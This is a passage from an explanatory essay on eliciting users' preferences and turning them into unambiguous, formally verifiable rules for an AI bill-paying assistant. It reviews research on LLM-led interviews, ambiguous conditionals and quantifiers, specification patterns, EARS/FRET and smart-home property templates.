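The idea of having a language model ask people what they want goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). Their model asked people open questions or invented borderline cases for them to judge, then used the answers to predict what they would want in new cases. The answers often led to better predictions than instructions the participants had written unaided. Participants also said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of.

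In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o conduct whole interviews with people who played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort that needed new software. The participants, mostly computer science students, read a description of their role and then typed answers for about half an hour. The model worked from a three-sentence instruction in 16 of the 33 interviews, and in the other 17 from a long guide to good interviewing that drew on the research into interviewers' mistakes.

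The researchers had listed 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the ski resort. With the short instruction, the model drew out 60.9% of these requirements fully and another 12.8% partly. With the long guide, it drew out fewer requirements, although readers of the transcripts saw fewer mistakes in those interviews.

The study has no human figure to compare with the 73.7%. Korn and colleagues took their human baseline from 18 interviews that trained students had led in an earlier study, and used it only to compare mistakes, which were about equally common in both sets of interviews. The task was also easier than a real one, because the "customers" had just read a description containing everything on the list. None of it was tacit, yet about a quarter still didn't come out. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably miss less of what a person is able to say. But they would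 do no better with facts that the person never thinks to mention, unless they asked about the right case.

Suggesting cases can steer the conversation. About 15% of the questions under the short instruction introduced something new, such as whether the salon would like a loyalty programme, and Korn and colleagues noticed that these suggestions sometimes had this effect. When the model asked one participant how a customer would make a booking, the participant said they weren't sure and asked for help, and the model wrote out the whole procedure for them. An expert who assessed GPT-written interview scripts for *GPT-Powered Elicitation Interview Script Generator for Requirements Engineering Training* (2024) similarly complained that the features under discussion seemed fixed from the start and that the scripts tended to ignore other stakeholders.

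If a person accepts whatever rule the model proposes, formal verification will later check the system against the model's rule rather than one the person came up with. But a model that never suggests anything won't help the person notice cases they have missed. The best compromise is probably for the model to suggest situations and let the person say what should happen. For example, "Your landlord sends new bank details. What should happen?" raises a case the person might have missed and leaves the answer to them, while "Shall I treat changed bank details as a new payee?" supplies an answer and encourages them to agree.

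Models may do better with single questions than with whole interviews. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) reports two controlled experiments in which follow-up questions written by GPT-4o were no worse than those written by people, and were better when the model had a list of common interviewer mistakes to avoid. For the bill-payer, this suggests that an engineer could set the main questions once for thousands of customers and the model could follow up on each person's answers.

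The model also needs to be persistent. When a participant seemed short of time, Korn's interviewer ended the interview quickly and skipped its usual closing questions, including the one about who else to talk to. That is considerate, but it makes impatient users' specifications less complete.

### When the principals disagree

When more than one person sets the rules, vague wording can hide disagreement. A couple with a joint account may both say "If the payee is new, check with me" and not notice that "me" is a different person each time. The practical way to find such disagreements is to put the same cases to each person separately and compare their answers. Once their rules are written in logic, software can also search for a situation in which one rule requires what another forbids.

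Prohibitions are easy to combine, because an assistant that does nothing obeys all of them. Conflicts start when somebody adds a duty, such as paying the rent.

Some disagreements can be settled by choosing the middle preference. Suppose three flatmates share an account and want the assistant to check with them about payments above £0, £20 and £100 respectively. If each prefers a limit closer to their own, the middle figure, £20, beats any other in a majority vote. It is also hard to manipulate. If the third flatmate claims to want £1,000, the middle figure is still £20, whereas the average would rise from £40 to £340.

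Voting on several rules at once can go badly wrong. Take again the month in which the account holds £700 and rent of £650 is due:

| | Pay the rent on time | Keep at least £200 in the account | No extra contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Chloe | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each flatmate's position makes sense. Ana would put in the missing £150, Ben would let the balance drop to £50, and Chloe would pay the rent late. But each rule wins by two votes to one, and no assistant can follow all three. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A verifier can prove that the three rules conflict, but it can't determine which one to drop. The flatmates could vote on packages of rules instead, but if each votes for their own, the result is a three-way tie.

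Bargaining theory offers another approach. For two people, the economist John Nash's solution picks the option with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u is how much each person values the option and d is how much each values what happens if they fail to agree. This tends to find compromises in which both gain. But somebody has to decide what happens without agreement, and that decision shifts the result. If the assistant pays nothing until a couple agree, the partner who doesn't mind late fees is in the stronger position. Nor can the formula say who gets a seat at the table, or whether Ana should have the last word about the rent because only her name is on the lease. The people involved have to settle these matters some other way before anyone calculates anything.

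ARIA wants to solve this on a much larger scale for its Safeguarded AI programme, because a specification for a power grid affects millions of people. In a 2024 call for proposals, ARIA offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of work on such questions. It asked for ways to let representative groups deliberate about safety specifications, and for methods of bargaining over differences that deliberation can't resolve. It also asked how to find out what risks a society will accept, for instance with the curves used in nuclear energy and aviation, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. An answer would help set the ε in the programme's harm limit.

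ARIA funded six teams. One, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, is using the mathematics of voting to combine people's safety preferences, and another, led by Aviv Ovadya at the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on deliberation. The programme's 2026 thesis says the methods must also work when people's preferences are only partly known. Ammann's goal is for specifications to come close to what the affected public "would endorse on reflection". That is a standard for judging a procedure, and it doesn't determine what a particular group should decide.

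### Questions for the bill-payer

The evidence above suggests an order of questions for the instruction about new payees, though nobody has tested the sequence as a whole. The questions come one at a time, because Korn's team found that asking several at once overwhelmed people. They start with real events so that the questioner doesn't suggest a rule too early. The answers are invented.

1. **Recent cases.** "Tell me about the last few times you paid someone for the first time." The person mentions a plumber, a charity and a parking app.
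2. **Purpose.** "What could go wrong if the assistant simply paid?" The person is worried about fraud, and adds that they once subscribed to the same streaming service twice. The second worry has little to do with new payees and needs a rule of its own.
3. **Other people.** "Who else uses this account, or would have to deal with it if you couldn't?" Nobody shares it, but a sister would step in. This question comes early because people in a hurry may never reach the end.
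4. **What counts as new.** The questioner offers cases: the landlord changes banks, the water company changes its name, a bill arrives from the plumber whom the person used to pay by hand. The person decides that a payee is new if no money has gone to that account number in the past two years, whoever sent it. The landlord's new account therefore counts as new, and the person is happy with that, since fraudsters often pretend that bank details have changed. The rule now assumes that the assistant can see two years of bank records, and somebody should write that assumption down.
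5. **Small sums.** "Is any amount too small to ask you about?" The person says £10. The questioner points out that thirty bills of £9 would come to £270, and the person adds a limit of £30 a month for all new payees together.
6. **Renewals.** "Your home insurance renews at £420 instead of £310. What should happen?" The insurer isn't a new payee, so the original instruction would let the payment through. The person wants to approve any rise of more than 10%.
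7. **Emergencies.** "Your boiler fails in January while you are on a flight, and a heating engineer you have never used wants a £150 deposit." The person's first answer is to pay. The questioner asks whether the answer would be the same for a stranger who only claimed that a bill was urgent. The person thinks again and decides that the sister may approve payments too.
8. **No reply.** "What if neither of you answers?" This comes after emergencies because it depends on who can approve. The person wants a reminder every day and no payment without approval. "Even if you have to pay a late fee?" Yes. "Even if a new electricity supplier might cut you off?" After a pause, still yes, but in that case the assistant should phone them both. This settles the choice between the two kinds of "until" in favour of the weak one, under which approval may never come.
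9. **Reading back.** The questioner sums up the rules and tries a case that hasn't come up, such as a £6 charge from a new payee when £28 of the monthly £30 has gone. The rules say to ask, and the person agrees. A second reader then goes through the transcript for words that could mean something else. Yes/no questions about the formal version have to wait until there is one.

A fixed form could collect some of these answers, such as the £10 and the 10%, but it would probably have missed the duplicate subscription. It is hard to know when to stop asking. A sensible approach is to keep offering new cases until several in a row leave the rules unchanged, although this can still miss a case that neither the person nor the questioner thinks of. The second reader will also have ambiguities to catch. For example, "a rise of more than 10%" could mean a rise from last month's bill or from last year's,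 and an energy bill can easily rise by more than 10% between September and January.

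## Wording a requirement so that it has one meaning

After the person answers the questions, somebody has to turn the answers into sentences that a translator can put into logic. A sentence can fit everything the person said and still have a second meaning that nobody noticed. In the original instruction, "If the payee is new, check with me", the first ambiguous word is "if".

### How professionals read "if"

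Fischbach and colleagues asked 104 people who work with requirements how they understood twelve conditional sentences. Four sentences came from a Mercedes-Benz document about an automatic car door and four from American and European space agency documents. The last four repeated the car-door sentences with abstract names in place of the events, as in "If event A and event B, then event C". Each set of four used "if", "when", "while" and "after" once. For each sentence, the respondents said when the consequence occurs and what happens if the condition does not occur. That gave 1,248 answers to each question.

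The first question asks whether a condition is only sufficient or also necessary. If it is only sufficient, the consequence must follow when the condition holds, but may or may not happen otherwise. If it is also necessary, the consequence must not happen unless the condition holds. Respondents treated the condition as only sufficient in 51% of answers and as also necessary in 46.9%. In the other 2.1%, they chose an option that the researchers had included to catch careless reading.

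Respondents placed the consequence at some indefinite point after the condition in 37.1% of answers, at the same time in 29.8% and immediately after in 20.1%. In the remaining 13%, they treated timing as irrelevant. On the sentence with the most agreement, 56 of the 104 respondents chose the same combination of answers. Even for that sentence, two respondents picked at random would both have chosen it less than 30% of the time.

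Familiarity with the subject shifted the answers by only a few points, and respondents still disagreed about whether the condition was necessary or only sufficient. For the car door, which everyone understands, 54.3% of the answers treated the condition as necessary, while for the space systems and the abstract sentences a small majority treated it as only sufficient. Familiarity had a larger effect on timing, where "at some later point" was the most common answer for the space systems (46.2%) but not for the car door. Years of experience made no detectable difference to whether respondents treated the condition as necessary or only sufficient.

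The choice of word also affected how respondents understood the timing. They largely agreed that "while" means "at the same time", which 84 of them chose for one such sentence. They disagreed most about "if" and "when". For one sentence with "when", 34 chose "at the same time", 43 "immediately after" and 19 "at some later point". Respondents did not agree on whether the condition was necessary, whichever word the sentence used.

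Each word appeared in only three sentences, so the effect of the word is hard to separate from the effect of the content. About 94% of the respondents worked in Germany, and the same share were not native speakers of English. The respondents were not lay people, but their experience didn't settle the first question, so there is little reason to expect untrained readers to agree more. Restricted languages such as EARS avoid the problem by fixing one reading in advance, but this works only if the person knows that reading.

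### Six readings of one instruction

The bill-payer's sentence has six readings, because there are two kinds of condition and three timings. The formulas are for a single payee and use *new* and *ask* as in the first section. If the condition is only sufficient, only the formula in the middle column has to hold. If it is also necessary, the formula in the right-hand column has to hold as well.

| When the assistant asks | Sufficient | Also necessary: add |
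|---|---|---|
| As the bill arrives | always (new → ask) | always (ask → new) |
| In the next state | always (new → next ask) | (not ask) and always ((next ask) → new) |
| Then or at any later point | always (new → eventually ask) | (not ask) weak until new |

If the condition is necessary, the assistant must never ask about a payee the person already knows. But the person also wants to approve steep price rises, such as the one in the home insurance. The insurer isn't new, so the assistant would be both required to ask about the increase and forbidden to ask. The person must therefore have meant the condition as sufficient but not necessary, although nothing in the sentence shows this.

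The timing matters as well. The "eventually" formula accepts this trace:

new, pay, ask, –

The assistant pays the stranger first and asks afterwards. Even the strictest reading in the table accepts a run in which the assistant asks as the bill arrives and pays in the next state without waiting for an answer, so requiring it to ask earlier doesn't solve the problem. None of the six readings mentions *pay* or *ok*, so none can restrict payment.

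The person needs a precedence property, which says that one event may not happen until another has happened. The formula from the first section is one:

always (new → ((not pay) weak until ok))

To get from the sentence to this formula, a reader has to take "check with me" as "wait for my approval" and infer that the payment must wait, though the sentence never mentions a payment. People do this so easily that they may not notice they have added anything. Once the precedence property is in place, the timing of the question matters less, because a late question can still delay a bill but can't lead to a payment without approval.

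Researchers can make mistakes at this point too. For a necessary condition, Fischbach and colleagues add the same formula whatever the timing:

always (not F → not eventually G)

Here F is the condition and G the consequence. Suppose nothing happens in the first state, and in the second the new payee's bill arrives and the assistant asks at once:

–, new and ask, –

Someone who reads the condition as necessary would want this behavior, since the only question comes with a new payee's bill. But F is false in the first state, so the formula forbids every question from then on and rejects the trace. It also conflicts with each of the three timing formulas. When a new bill follows a state without one, the timing formula requires a question that the extra formula forbids, so no assistant could obey both.

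The mistake probably comes from a change of scope. In the questionnaire, "F does not occur" describes a whole run, whereas the formula applies separately to every state in which F is false. This doesn't affect the survey's results, because the respondents never saw the formula. But the mistake appeared in a published paper about the ambiguity of conditionals, and a single short trace is enough to reveal it.

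### Numbers, passives and pronouns

People misread amounts and limits as well as conditionals. In *How do Quantifiers Affect the Quality of Requirements?* (Winter, Femmer and Vogelsang, 2020), 51 participants, nearly all with a background in computing, matched sentences to pictures. Each participant saw nine kinds of quantity, worded both affirmatively, such as "at least", and negatively, such as "no less than". The paper reports that the negative wording caused significantly more errors for five kinds, but its significance tests support only four: "all", "at least", "less than" and "exactly".

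The result for "more than" was the opposite, but the comparison was poor. The affirmative sentence was "At more than 5 deficits the signal token turns red", and its supposed negative equivalent, "Not only defective machines are displayed in the system", contains no number.

Almost 60% of the participants got the affirmative sentence wrong, and many of them picked the picture that showed exactly five. "At least" and "at most" caused fewer errors, so Winter and colleagues recommend them over "more than" and "less than". A writer who follows this advice has to be careful with the number. If the insurance rises from £310 to £341, an increase of exactly 10%, a rule against rises of "more than 10%" allows it, while a rule against rises of "at least 10%" blocks it. The person has to say which rule they want.

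Guides to writing requirements also warn against the passive voice, because it can hide who does what. "New payees must be checked" doesn't specify whether the assistant or the person does the checking. The evidence that this causes harm has weakened over time. *On The Impact of Passive Voice Requirements on Domain Modelling* (Femmer, Kučera and Vetrò, 2014) describes an experiment in which 15 students read seven requirements and drew diagrams of the people and things in them and the links between them. Students who read passive sentences missed an average of 7.88 links, compared with 4.14 for those who read active ones. They did not miss significantly more of the people or things.

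Ten years later, Frattini, Fucci and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements on Domain Modeling* (2024). Once they allowed for differences in skill between students, and for students who left a thing out of the model also losing its links, the effect was no longer significant. They also cite a study of car-industry documents in which experts found most passive sentences unproblematic, because the surrounding text supplied what was missing.

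*Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) describes a new experiment by the same group, with 25 participants from industry and universities. Passive voice again had only a minor effect. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues, 2024) estimates from the new data that a passive sentence leads to more missing links in about 45% of cases, fewer in 25% and the same number in 30%.

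Ambiguous pronouns did much more harm in the new experiment, particularly by leading participants to draw wrong links. Frattini and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, closer to the bill-payer's situation, in which students turned written requirements into more formal ones and misinterpreted 20–37% of the ambiguous pronouns. An instruction such as "If a new supplier replaces an old one, don't pay it until I say so" carries this risk because "it" could mean either supplier.

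### Does ambiguity do any harm?

All these experiments measure misreading, but they don't test whether it ruins projects. The best-known attempts to find out suggest that it rarely does.

De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, studied a Dutch software project that used more than 40,000 working hours against an estimate of 10,000. The project was cancelled after testers found over 100 serious problems, many of which the contractor blamed on unclear requirements. Three experienced professionals read a sample of 102 requirements and gave differing interpretations of 66. But when the researchers traced 40 of the serious problems to their causes, only one came from an ambiguous requirement, which asked for processing "within a reasonable time frame". Fixing that problem took about 550 hours.

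Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, a study of a successful project with 205 requirements. Ribeiro (2016) reports in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* that the team traced three of the 100 defects they examined to ambiguity, and that all three were cheap to repair.

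Ribeiro objects that both studies examined random samples, which can miss a rare but expensive mistake. This objection is weaker against the Dutch study, because de Bruijn and Dekkers first read all 109 relevant problems and made sure their sample included the five that seemed most likely to come from ambiguity. Still, each study covers only one project.

In *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* (Ribeiro and Berry, 2020), Ribeiro looked for ambiguities that people tend not to notice, such as a misplaced "only" or a plural that could mean "each" or "all together". The requirements of three projects contained an average of one such ambiguity every 15 pages. Ribeiro then asked each project's chief requirements engineer about the ambiguities most likely to do damage. None had caused an expensive fault. Ribeiro and Berry explain that the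 engineers seem to have settled on the same meaning without realising there was another.

This is reasonable evidence that a competent team can work from ambiguous sentences, although the last finding depends on the judgement of one engineer per project. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) describe one exception, in which a rule about pumps and a water level had four possible readings and the engineers assumed a dangerous one without discussion.

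### When the reader is a machine

The projects that coped with ambiguity had protections that the bill-payer mostly lacks. In the Dutch project, the contractor knew from the start that the requirements were unclear and spent 180 hours on workshops with the customer. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that a document that looks good may be more dangerous, because developers have less reason to question it. The same may apply to a tidy sentence from an AI assistant, or to a formula, because both look good.

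The developers also used common sense about things the requirements left out. At least 14 of the 40 problems matched no written requirement, but the contractor accepted many of these complaints because they seemed reasonable. A verifier cannot make such judgements. If a translator picks the reading that lets the assistant pay before asking, the verifier will prove that the assistant follows that reading. A human bookkeeper with the same misunderstanding might still hesitate before sending £4,000 to a stranger.

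The engineers in Ribeiro's projects settled on the same meanings, probably because they shared a field and a project. Fischbach's respondents saw only isolated sentences and often disagreed. Someone who types one line to an assistant is more like Fischbach's respondents, though a transcript of the earlier questions would supply some of the missing context. A language model that translates the line may have learned the most common human reading, but "if" hardly has one.

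The findings about failed projects therefore don't apply well to a sentence translated directly into logic, though they apply better if somebody questions the wording first. Tjong, Hartley and Berry recommend asking the client about any ambiguity found in the client's document, even when the reader feels sure of the meaning.

### Rules for writing the sentence

The evidence supports a short list of rules, some more strongly than others.

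1. State the negative case. Fischbach and colleagues recommend this because readers split almost evenly on it. "If the payee is not new, this rule does not require approval" removes the doubt.
2. Say what must not happen, and until when. This follows from the logic of the example. The survey did not test "before" or "until".
3. Use "while" for things that happen together, and don't rely on "if" or "when" to convey timing.
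4. Prefer "at least" and "at most", and ask what should happen at the exact limit.
5. Repeat the noun wherever a pronoun could refer to two things.
6. Replace words such as "reasonable" with a number or a test that the person accepts.
7. Name whoever acts. The evidence against the passive is weak, but this costs almost nothing.

Rewriting a requirement can remove its ambiguity. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five ambiguous requirements in half a day, increasing their average length from 25 words to 46. Reviewers then agreed on the meaning of four. The fifth still contained a vague word, because removing it would have forced a particular design on the contractor. But nobody checked whether the new versions matched what the customer wanted.

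With the answers from the previous section, the bill-payer's eight words grow to more than a hundred:

> A payee is new if no money has gone from my account to the payee's account number in the past two years. A bill from a new payee is small if it is for at most £10 and would bring the month's total of small bills to at most £30. The assistant pays small bills without asking. When any other bill arrives from a new payee, the assistant asks my sister and me that same day to approve it. The assistant does not pay that bill until my sister or I approve it, even if neither of us ever answers. If a payee is not new, this rule does not require approval, but another rule may.

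The person never said "the same day", so somebody has to confirm it. The clearer wording also exposes a mistake in the rules. A fraudster can send a bill for £9, which the assistant pays without asking. Money has now gone to that account number, so the fraudster is no longer a new payee, and this rule lets through a second bill, this time for £900. The rule about price rises might stop the second bill, but only if it covers one-off bills. The simplest fix is to add that payments of small bills don't count when deciding whether a payee is new.

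## Giving lay users forms to fill in

The bill-payer's rule about new payees now runs to more than a hundred words, and few people would take that much care over an instruction to an assistant. Filling in a form takes less effort. The designer writes sentences with blanks and attaches a formula to each, and the user only has to pick a sentence and fill in its blanks. A program can then produce the completed formula without interpreting any English, so the translation is correct if the designer's formula is. The user can still pick the wrong sentence, or find that none of them fits.

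### Eight patterns and five scopes

Forms of this kind began as an aid for engineers. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, start with the rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. Writing this rule in LTL takes five nested "until" operators. They suspected that engineers need only a small part of what the logic can express, and drew up a catalogue of eight patterns to cover that part. To test this, they collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects, and found that 511 (92%) fitted a pattern.

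| Pattern | Meaning | For the bill-payer | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | After every P comes an S | After a new payee's bill comes a question | 245 |
| Universality | P holds throughout | The payment log stays on | 119 |
| Absence | P never happens | The assistant never pays this payee | 85 |
| Precedence | No P without an earlier S | No payment without earlier approval | 26 |
| Existence | P happens at least once | The assistant sends a summary | 26 |
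| Chains and counts (three patterns) | Longer sequences, or a limit on how often P happens | At most two payments to this payee | 10 |
| No pattern fits | | | 44 |

The 92% slightly overstates how well the catalogue covers specifications. Dwyer and colleagues, with their collaborators and students, wrote 139 of the specifications after the catalogue existed, and all of those fitted. Without them the share is 372 out of 416, or 89%. Most of the specifications had also already been written in a formal language, so the survey provides little evidence about goals that nobody managed to formalise. It does show that specialists make mistakes in raw logic, since in about ten cases the formula made no sense or plainly differed from its description.

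A pattern also needs a scope, which is the stretch of the run where it applies. The catalogue has five: the whole run, before an event, after an event, between two events, and after one event until another. For the new-payee rule, a user could pick the absence pattern with the scope "after Q until R", where P is a payment to this payee, Q is the arrival of a new payee's bill and R is the person's approval. The catalogue's website lists the formula for each combination on the page *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*. With the blanks filled in, this one becomes

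always ((new and not ok) → ((not pay) weak until ok))

This is equivalent to the formula in the first section despite the extra "not ok", because "(not pay) weak until ok" is already true in any state where the approval arrives.

But a user could just as easily pick "between Q and R", since "don't pay between the bill and my approval" sounds like the same rule. Its formula is

always ((new and not ok and eventually ok) → ((not pay) until ok))

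and it restricts the assistant only if approval eventually comes. If the person never answers, the formula accepts this trace:

new, pay, –

The assistant has paid a stranger without approval, yet a verifier would report no violation. Dwyer and colleagues explain that "after–until" continues to apply when the closing event never happens and "between" does not, but a lay user who sees the two in a menu has no reason to suspect this difference.

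The catalogue handles another ambiguity better. Fischbach's respondents split almost evenly on whether the condition in an "if" sentence is only sufficient or also necessary. The catalogue has a separate pattern for each requirement. "A question follows every new payee's bill" is a response property, and "no question comes without an earlier new payee's bill" is a precedence property. According to the catalogue's page *Response Property Pattern*, a response property allows the effect to occur without the cause. A user who wants both properties therefore has to choose both patterns.

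### Restricted English: EARS and FRET

A designer can offer users a few permitted sentence forms instead of a menu. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2009) argue in *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)* that free text is inherently imprecise, but that translating it into diagrams or symbols can introduce new errors. EARS therefore uses English sentences and gives each keyword one meaning. Glinz lists the forms, with examples from aircraft engines, in the lecture slides *Requirements Engineering I*. "When" introduces an event, "while" a state, "where" an optional feature, and "if … then" an unwanted situation such as a faulty airspeed reading. A sentence with no keyword applies without restriction.

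The new-payee rule takes two EARS sentences:

> When a bill arrives from a new payee, the assistant shall ask me to approve it.
>
> While a new payee's bill awaits approval, the assistant shall not pay it.

The "while" sentence states the protection that the original instruction left unsaid. The "when" sentence still sets no deadline, and Fischbach's respondents disagreed about the timing that "when" implies. EARS makes clear that the bill's arrival is an event, but somebody has to decide how soon the question must follow.

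FRET, an open-source tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, has a separate field for that. A requirement in its language, FRETish, consists of a scope, a condition, a component, the word "shall", a timing and a response, and the user may leave some of these out. The editor colours each field as the user types and shows help for it. The combination of fields selects one of a large set of templates (160 in one version), each with its own formula. The protective half of the new-payee rule could read:

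> in awaiting_approval mode the assistant shall always satisfy no_payment

FRETish looks like English, but its users have to learn its conventions. If they leave out the scope, the requirement applies to the whole run. A condition such as "if altitude_hold_selected" triggers the response at the moment the pilot selects altitude hold. Anyone who reads "if" as "as long as" can easily miss this.

FRET is for developers. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends it to requirements that involve probabilities, on the grounds that many developers would make mistakes in probabilistic logic or couldn't write it at all. Similar forms could eventually express limits on risk, such as the limit ARIA proposes for harm.

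### Do patterns help people get the meaning right?

Dwyer and colleagues expected patterns to produce more correct specifications, but said that only experiments with people could settle it. The largest test of people writing specifications came twenty years later, in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019). The researchers randomly assigned 215 computing students in Vienna to one of three languages: LTL, Dwyer's patterns, or EPL, in which the user writes queries that monitor a stream of events. The students had a week to study their language and could bring notes. They then formalised five rules from banking, medicine and building work. One rule required contractors to hand out a leaflet about lead paint before renovating an old house.

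Three experts graded each answer for grammar and, separately, for meaning. The average scores for meaning were:

| | LTL | Patterns | EPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 50% | 38% |
| Master's students | 31% | 47% | 50% |
| Students at either level with a year or more of work experience | 31% | 49% | 44% |

Students in every group did clearly better with patterns than with LTL, and they took about as long with either. The difference was mostly in meaning, because many LTL answers were grammatical but expressed the wrong rule. Czepa and colleagues illustrate this mistake with the rule that one activity must not happen until another has. The formula "eventually the first and eventually the second" is valid LTL, but it doesn't specify their order.

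The students' confidence was a poor indicator of their results. Master's students who wrote LTL scored much lower on meaning than those who used patterns, but they were almost as likely to agree that their answer was correct (46% of answers, compared with 51% for patterns).

Patterns also help people who only have to read a specification. In two earlier experiments by Czepa and Zdun, a total of 216 participants saw a specification and a trace and judged whether a stated verdict on the trace was right. Czepa and colleagues report that participants understood patterns significantly better than either LTL or EPL.

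This is good evidence that patterns are easier than raw logic, but it's less encouraging for lay users, because even computing students with a week's notice got only about half the marks for meaning. An older experiment, described by Mondragon and Salamah in *Supporting Documentation for the 2003 SPS-Prospec Experiment*, suggests one reason. Students, researchers and instructors from computer science departments took a 30-minute tutorial and then matched English rules to patterns and scopes. One rule required that a list be emptied before it was deleted. Six participants chose the precedence pattern with a "before" scope, a combination that needs three different events, although the rule mentions only two.

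The word "before" probably misled them. The correct answer was the absence pattern: no deletion occurs after the list has something in it until it is empty. The new-payee rule has the same structure, so someone who thinks "approval before payment" could make the same mistake.

### What people want from a smart home

Dwyer's catalogue came from engineers' specifications. Zhang, He and colleagues wanted a form for untrained users, so in *AutoTap* (2019) they began by asking what such users want. They recruited 71 Americans who owned smart devices and asked each to write ten statements about how a home with 27 such devices should behave, preferably five about what should always be true and five about what should never be true. Half the participants saw four examples first. Nearly all the statements fitted seven templates.

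| Template | Example | Share without examples | Share with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state always or never holds | The fridge is always on | 40.6% | 14.7% |
| An event never happens | The thermostat never goes above 75°F | 24.1% | 14.5% |
| A state lasts longer, or no longer, than a set time | The lights stay on for at least 30 seconds | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| States always or never occur together | The washing machine and dishwasher never run at once | 0.3% | 0.2% |
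| A state always or never holds during others | The stove is off if nobody is home | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| An event happens only, or never, during some state | Nobody opens the window while the air conditioning is on | 26.3% | 40.7% |
| An event always or never follows another within a set time | The door locks after I come in | 5.3% | 13.8% |

Four examples were enough to shift the shares considerably, so the examples printed on a form are likely to affect what people ask for. The participants were not typical of the public, since 24% had a degree or job in computing or technology and only 9% were 45 or older.

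The form built on these templates asks a user to choose a template and then pick devices, states and events from drop-down lists. Each choice has a fixed formula. For two states that should never occur together, it is

always not (A and B)

To fill in some blanks, people have to decide things they had left open. Someone who wants the door to lock after they come in has to state a time limit, because the template has a blank for one. The time limit turns a vague duty into a safety property, as the deadline did for the bill-payer's question. All seven templates yield safety properties.

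The drop-down lists also separate events from states, which ordinary English often blurs. "The window should never be opened while the AC is on" is about the event of opening. If the window is already open when the AC starts, nobody breaks that rule, though just as much electricity is wasted. A person worried about waste needs the template for states.

The templates are stricter about exceptions than the wishes they express. Zhang and colleagues asked for statements that should hold at all times "with only occasional exceptions, if any", but "always" in LTL allows none. A rule that a fridge should always be on therefore forbids switching it off to defrost it.

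### One property or several rules

Most smart-home apps ask users for rules of the form "if this happens, then do that". In their second study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people do better by stating properties instead. They randomly assigned 78 participants to a form for writing either properties or event rules. Both forms offered the same devices, states and events, and the event rules could include an extra condition introduced by "while". After a short tutorial, each participant did seven tasks drawn at random from a set of 14.

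One task concerned a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on the cord of the curtains whenever they are open. The property takes one line: the vacuum is never on while the curtains are open. With event rules, the participant has to think of both ways in which the trouble can start:

- If the vacuum starts while the curtains are open, close the curtains.
- If the curtains open while the vacuum is running, turn it off.

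Fewer than 5% of participants with the rule form wrote both rules, while more than 55% with the property form gave a correct property.

A rule responds to an event, so preventing a forbidden combination of conditions can take a separate rule for each condition, since any of them may be the last to become true. A property states only the combination, and software works out which events matter. AutoTap builds a model of the devices, finds every step that leads from an acceptable state to a forbidden one, and writes a rule to reverse each step. For a window that should be closed in the rain, it produces one rule that closes the window when rain starts and another that closes it if somebody opens it during rain. When Zhang and colleagues gave AutoTap the 158 correct sets of properties that participants had written, it found suitable rules for 157. It failed on an oven door that had to close and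 lock at once.

That method would not be safe for payments. AutoTap tolerates a brief violation as long as a rule ends it immediately, so the vacuum may keep running for a moment after the curtains open. Payments are hard to reverse, so the bill-payer's property has to be checked by the small program between the assistant and the bank, which can block a payment before it goes through.

Zhang and colleagues report that the group using properties had a higher share of correct answers on all 14 tasks. The difference was statistically significant on five, generally those that needed several rules. On tasks that needed only one rule, such as keeping a room from getting too hot, the two groups did about equally well.

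Several people who used the property form for the vacuum chose "always occur together" instead of "never". Their property requires the vacuum to run exactly when the curtains are open, so opening the curtains would start it. On another task, which needed two properties or six rules, everyone missed some of the unusual cases. (That would leave both groups at zero, which is hard to reconcile with a lead on all 14 tasks.) When asked to postpone vacuuming while guests were in the house, most participants stopped the vacuum but forgot to restart it afterwards, much as the bill-payer's first formula blocked payments but never made the assistant ask.

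The choice of tasks also favoured properties. Zhang and colleagues based the tasks on wishes from the first study and ensured that each template could solve at least two, so they warn that the results don't show how often properties would help in real homes. In the first study, only about 2% of the statements from people who saw no examples, and 8% from those who did, were about combinations of states, like those of the vacuum and the curtains. People also didn't rate the property form higher. They gave it an average of 63.2 on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, against 70.4 for the rule form, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). An app maker who relied only on user ratings might well choose the rule form, even though it produces more mistakes.

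### When to use a form

Neither Czepa's team nor Zhang's compared a form with free text, and both gave people a goal to express instead of asking for their own. The case for forms over typed instructions therefore rests partly on reasoning. It is strongest where many people want nearly the same thing, the same few facts decide each case, and a mistake is expensive. Paying new payees fits all three. A bank or the maker of an assistant could offer this:

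> Never pay a bill from a new payee until [my sister or I] approve it. A payee is new if no money has gone to its account number in the past [two years]. The assistant may pay bills of at most [£10] without asking, up to [£30] a month for all new payees together.

The user sees no patterns or scopes, because the form's designer has already chosen "after–until" over "between". The designer can also close a loophole once for every customer, such as the one that let a fraudster follow a £9 bill with one for £900. Few people would spot that loophole in their own instructions, but a professional who tests the form for months probably would. If the professional misses it, every customer is exposed to the same fraud.

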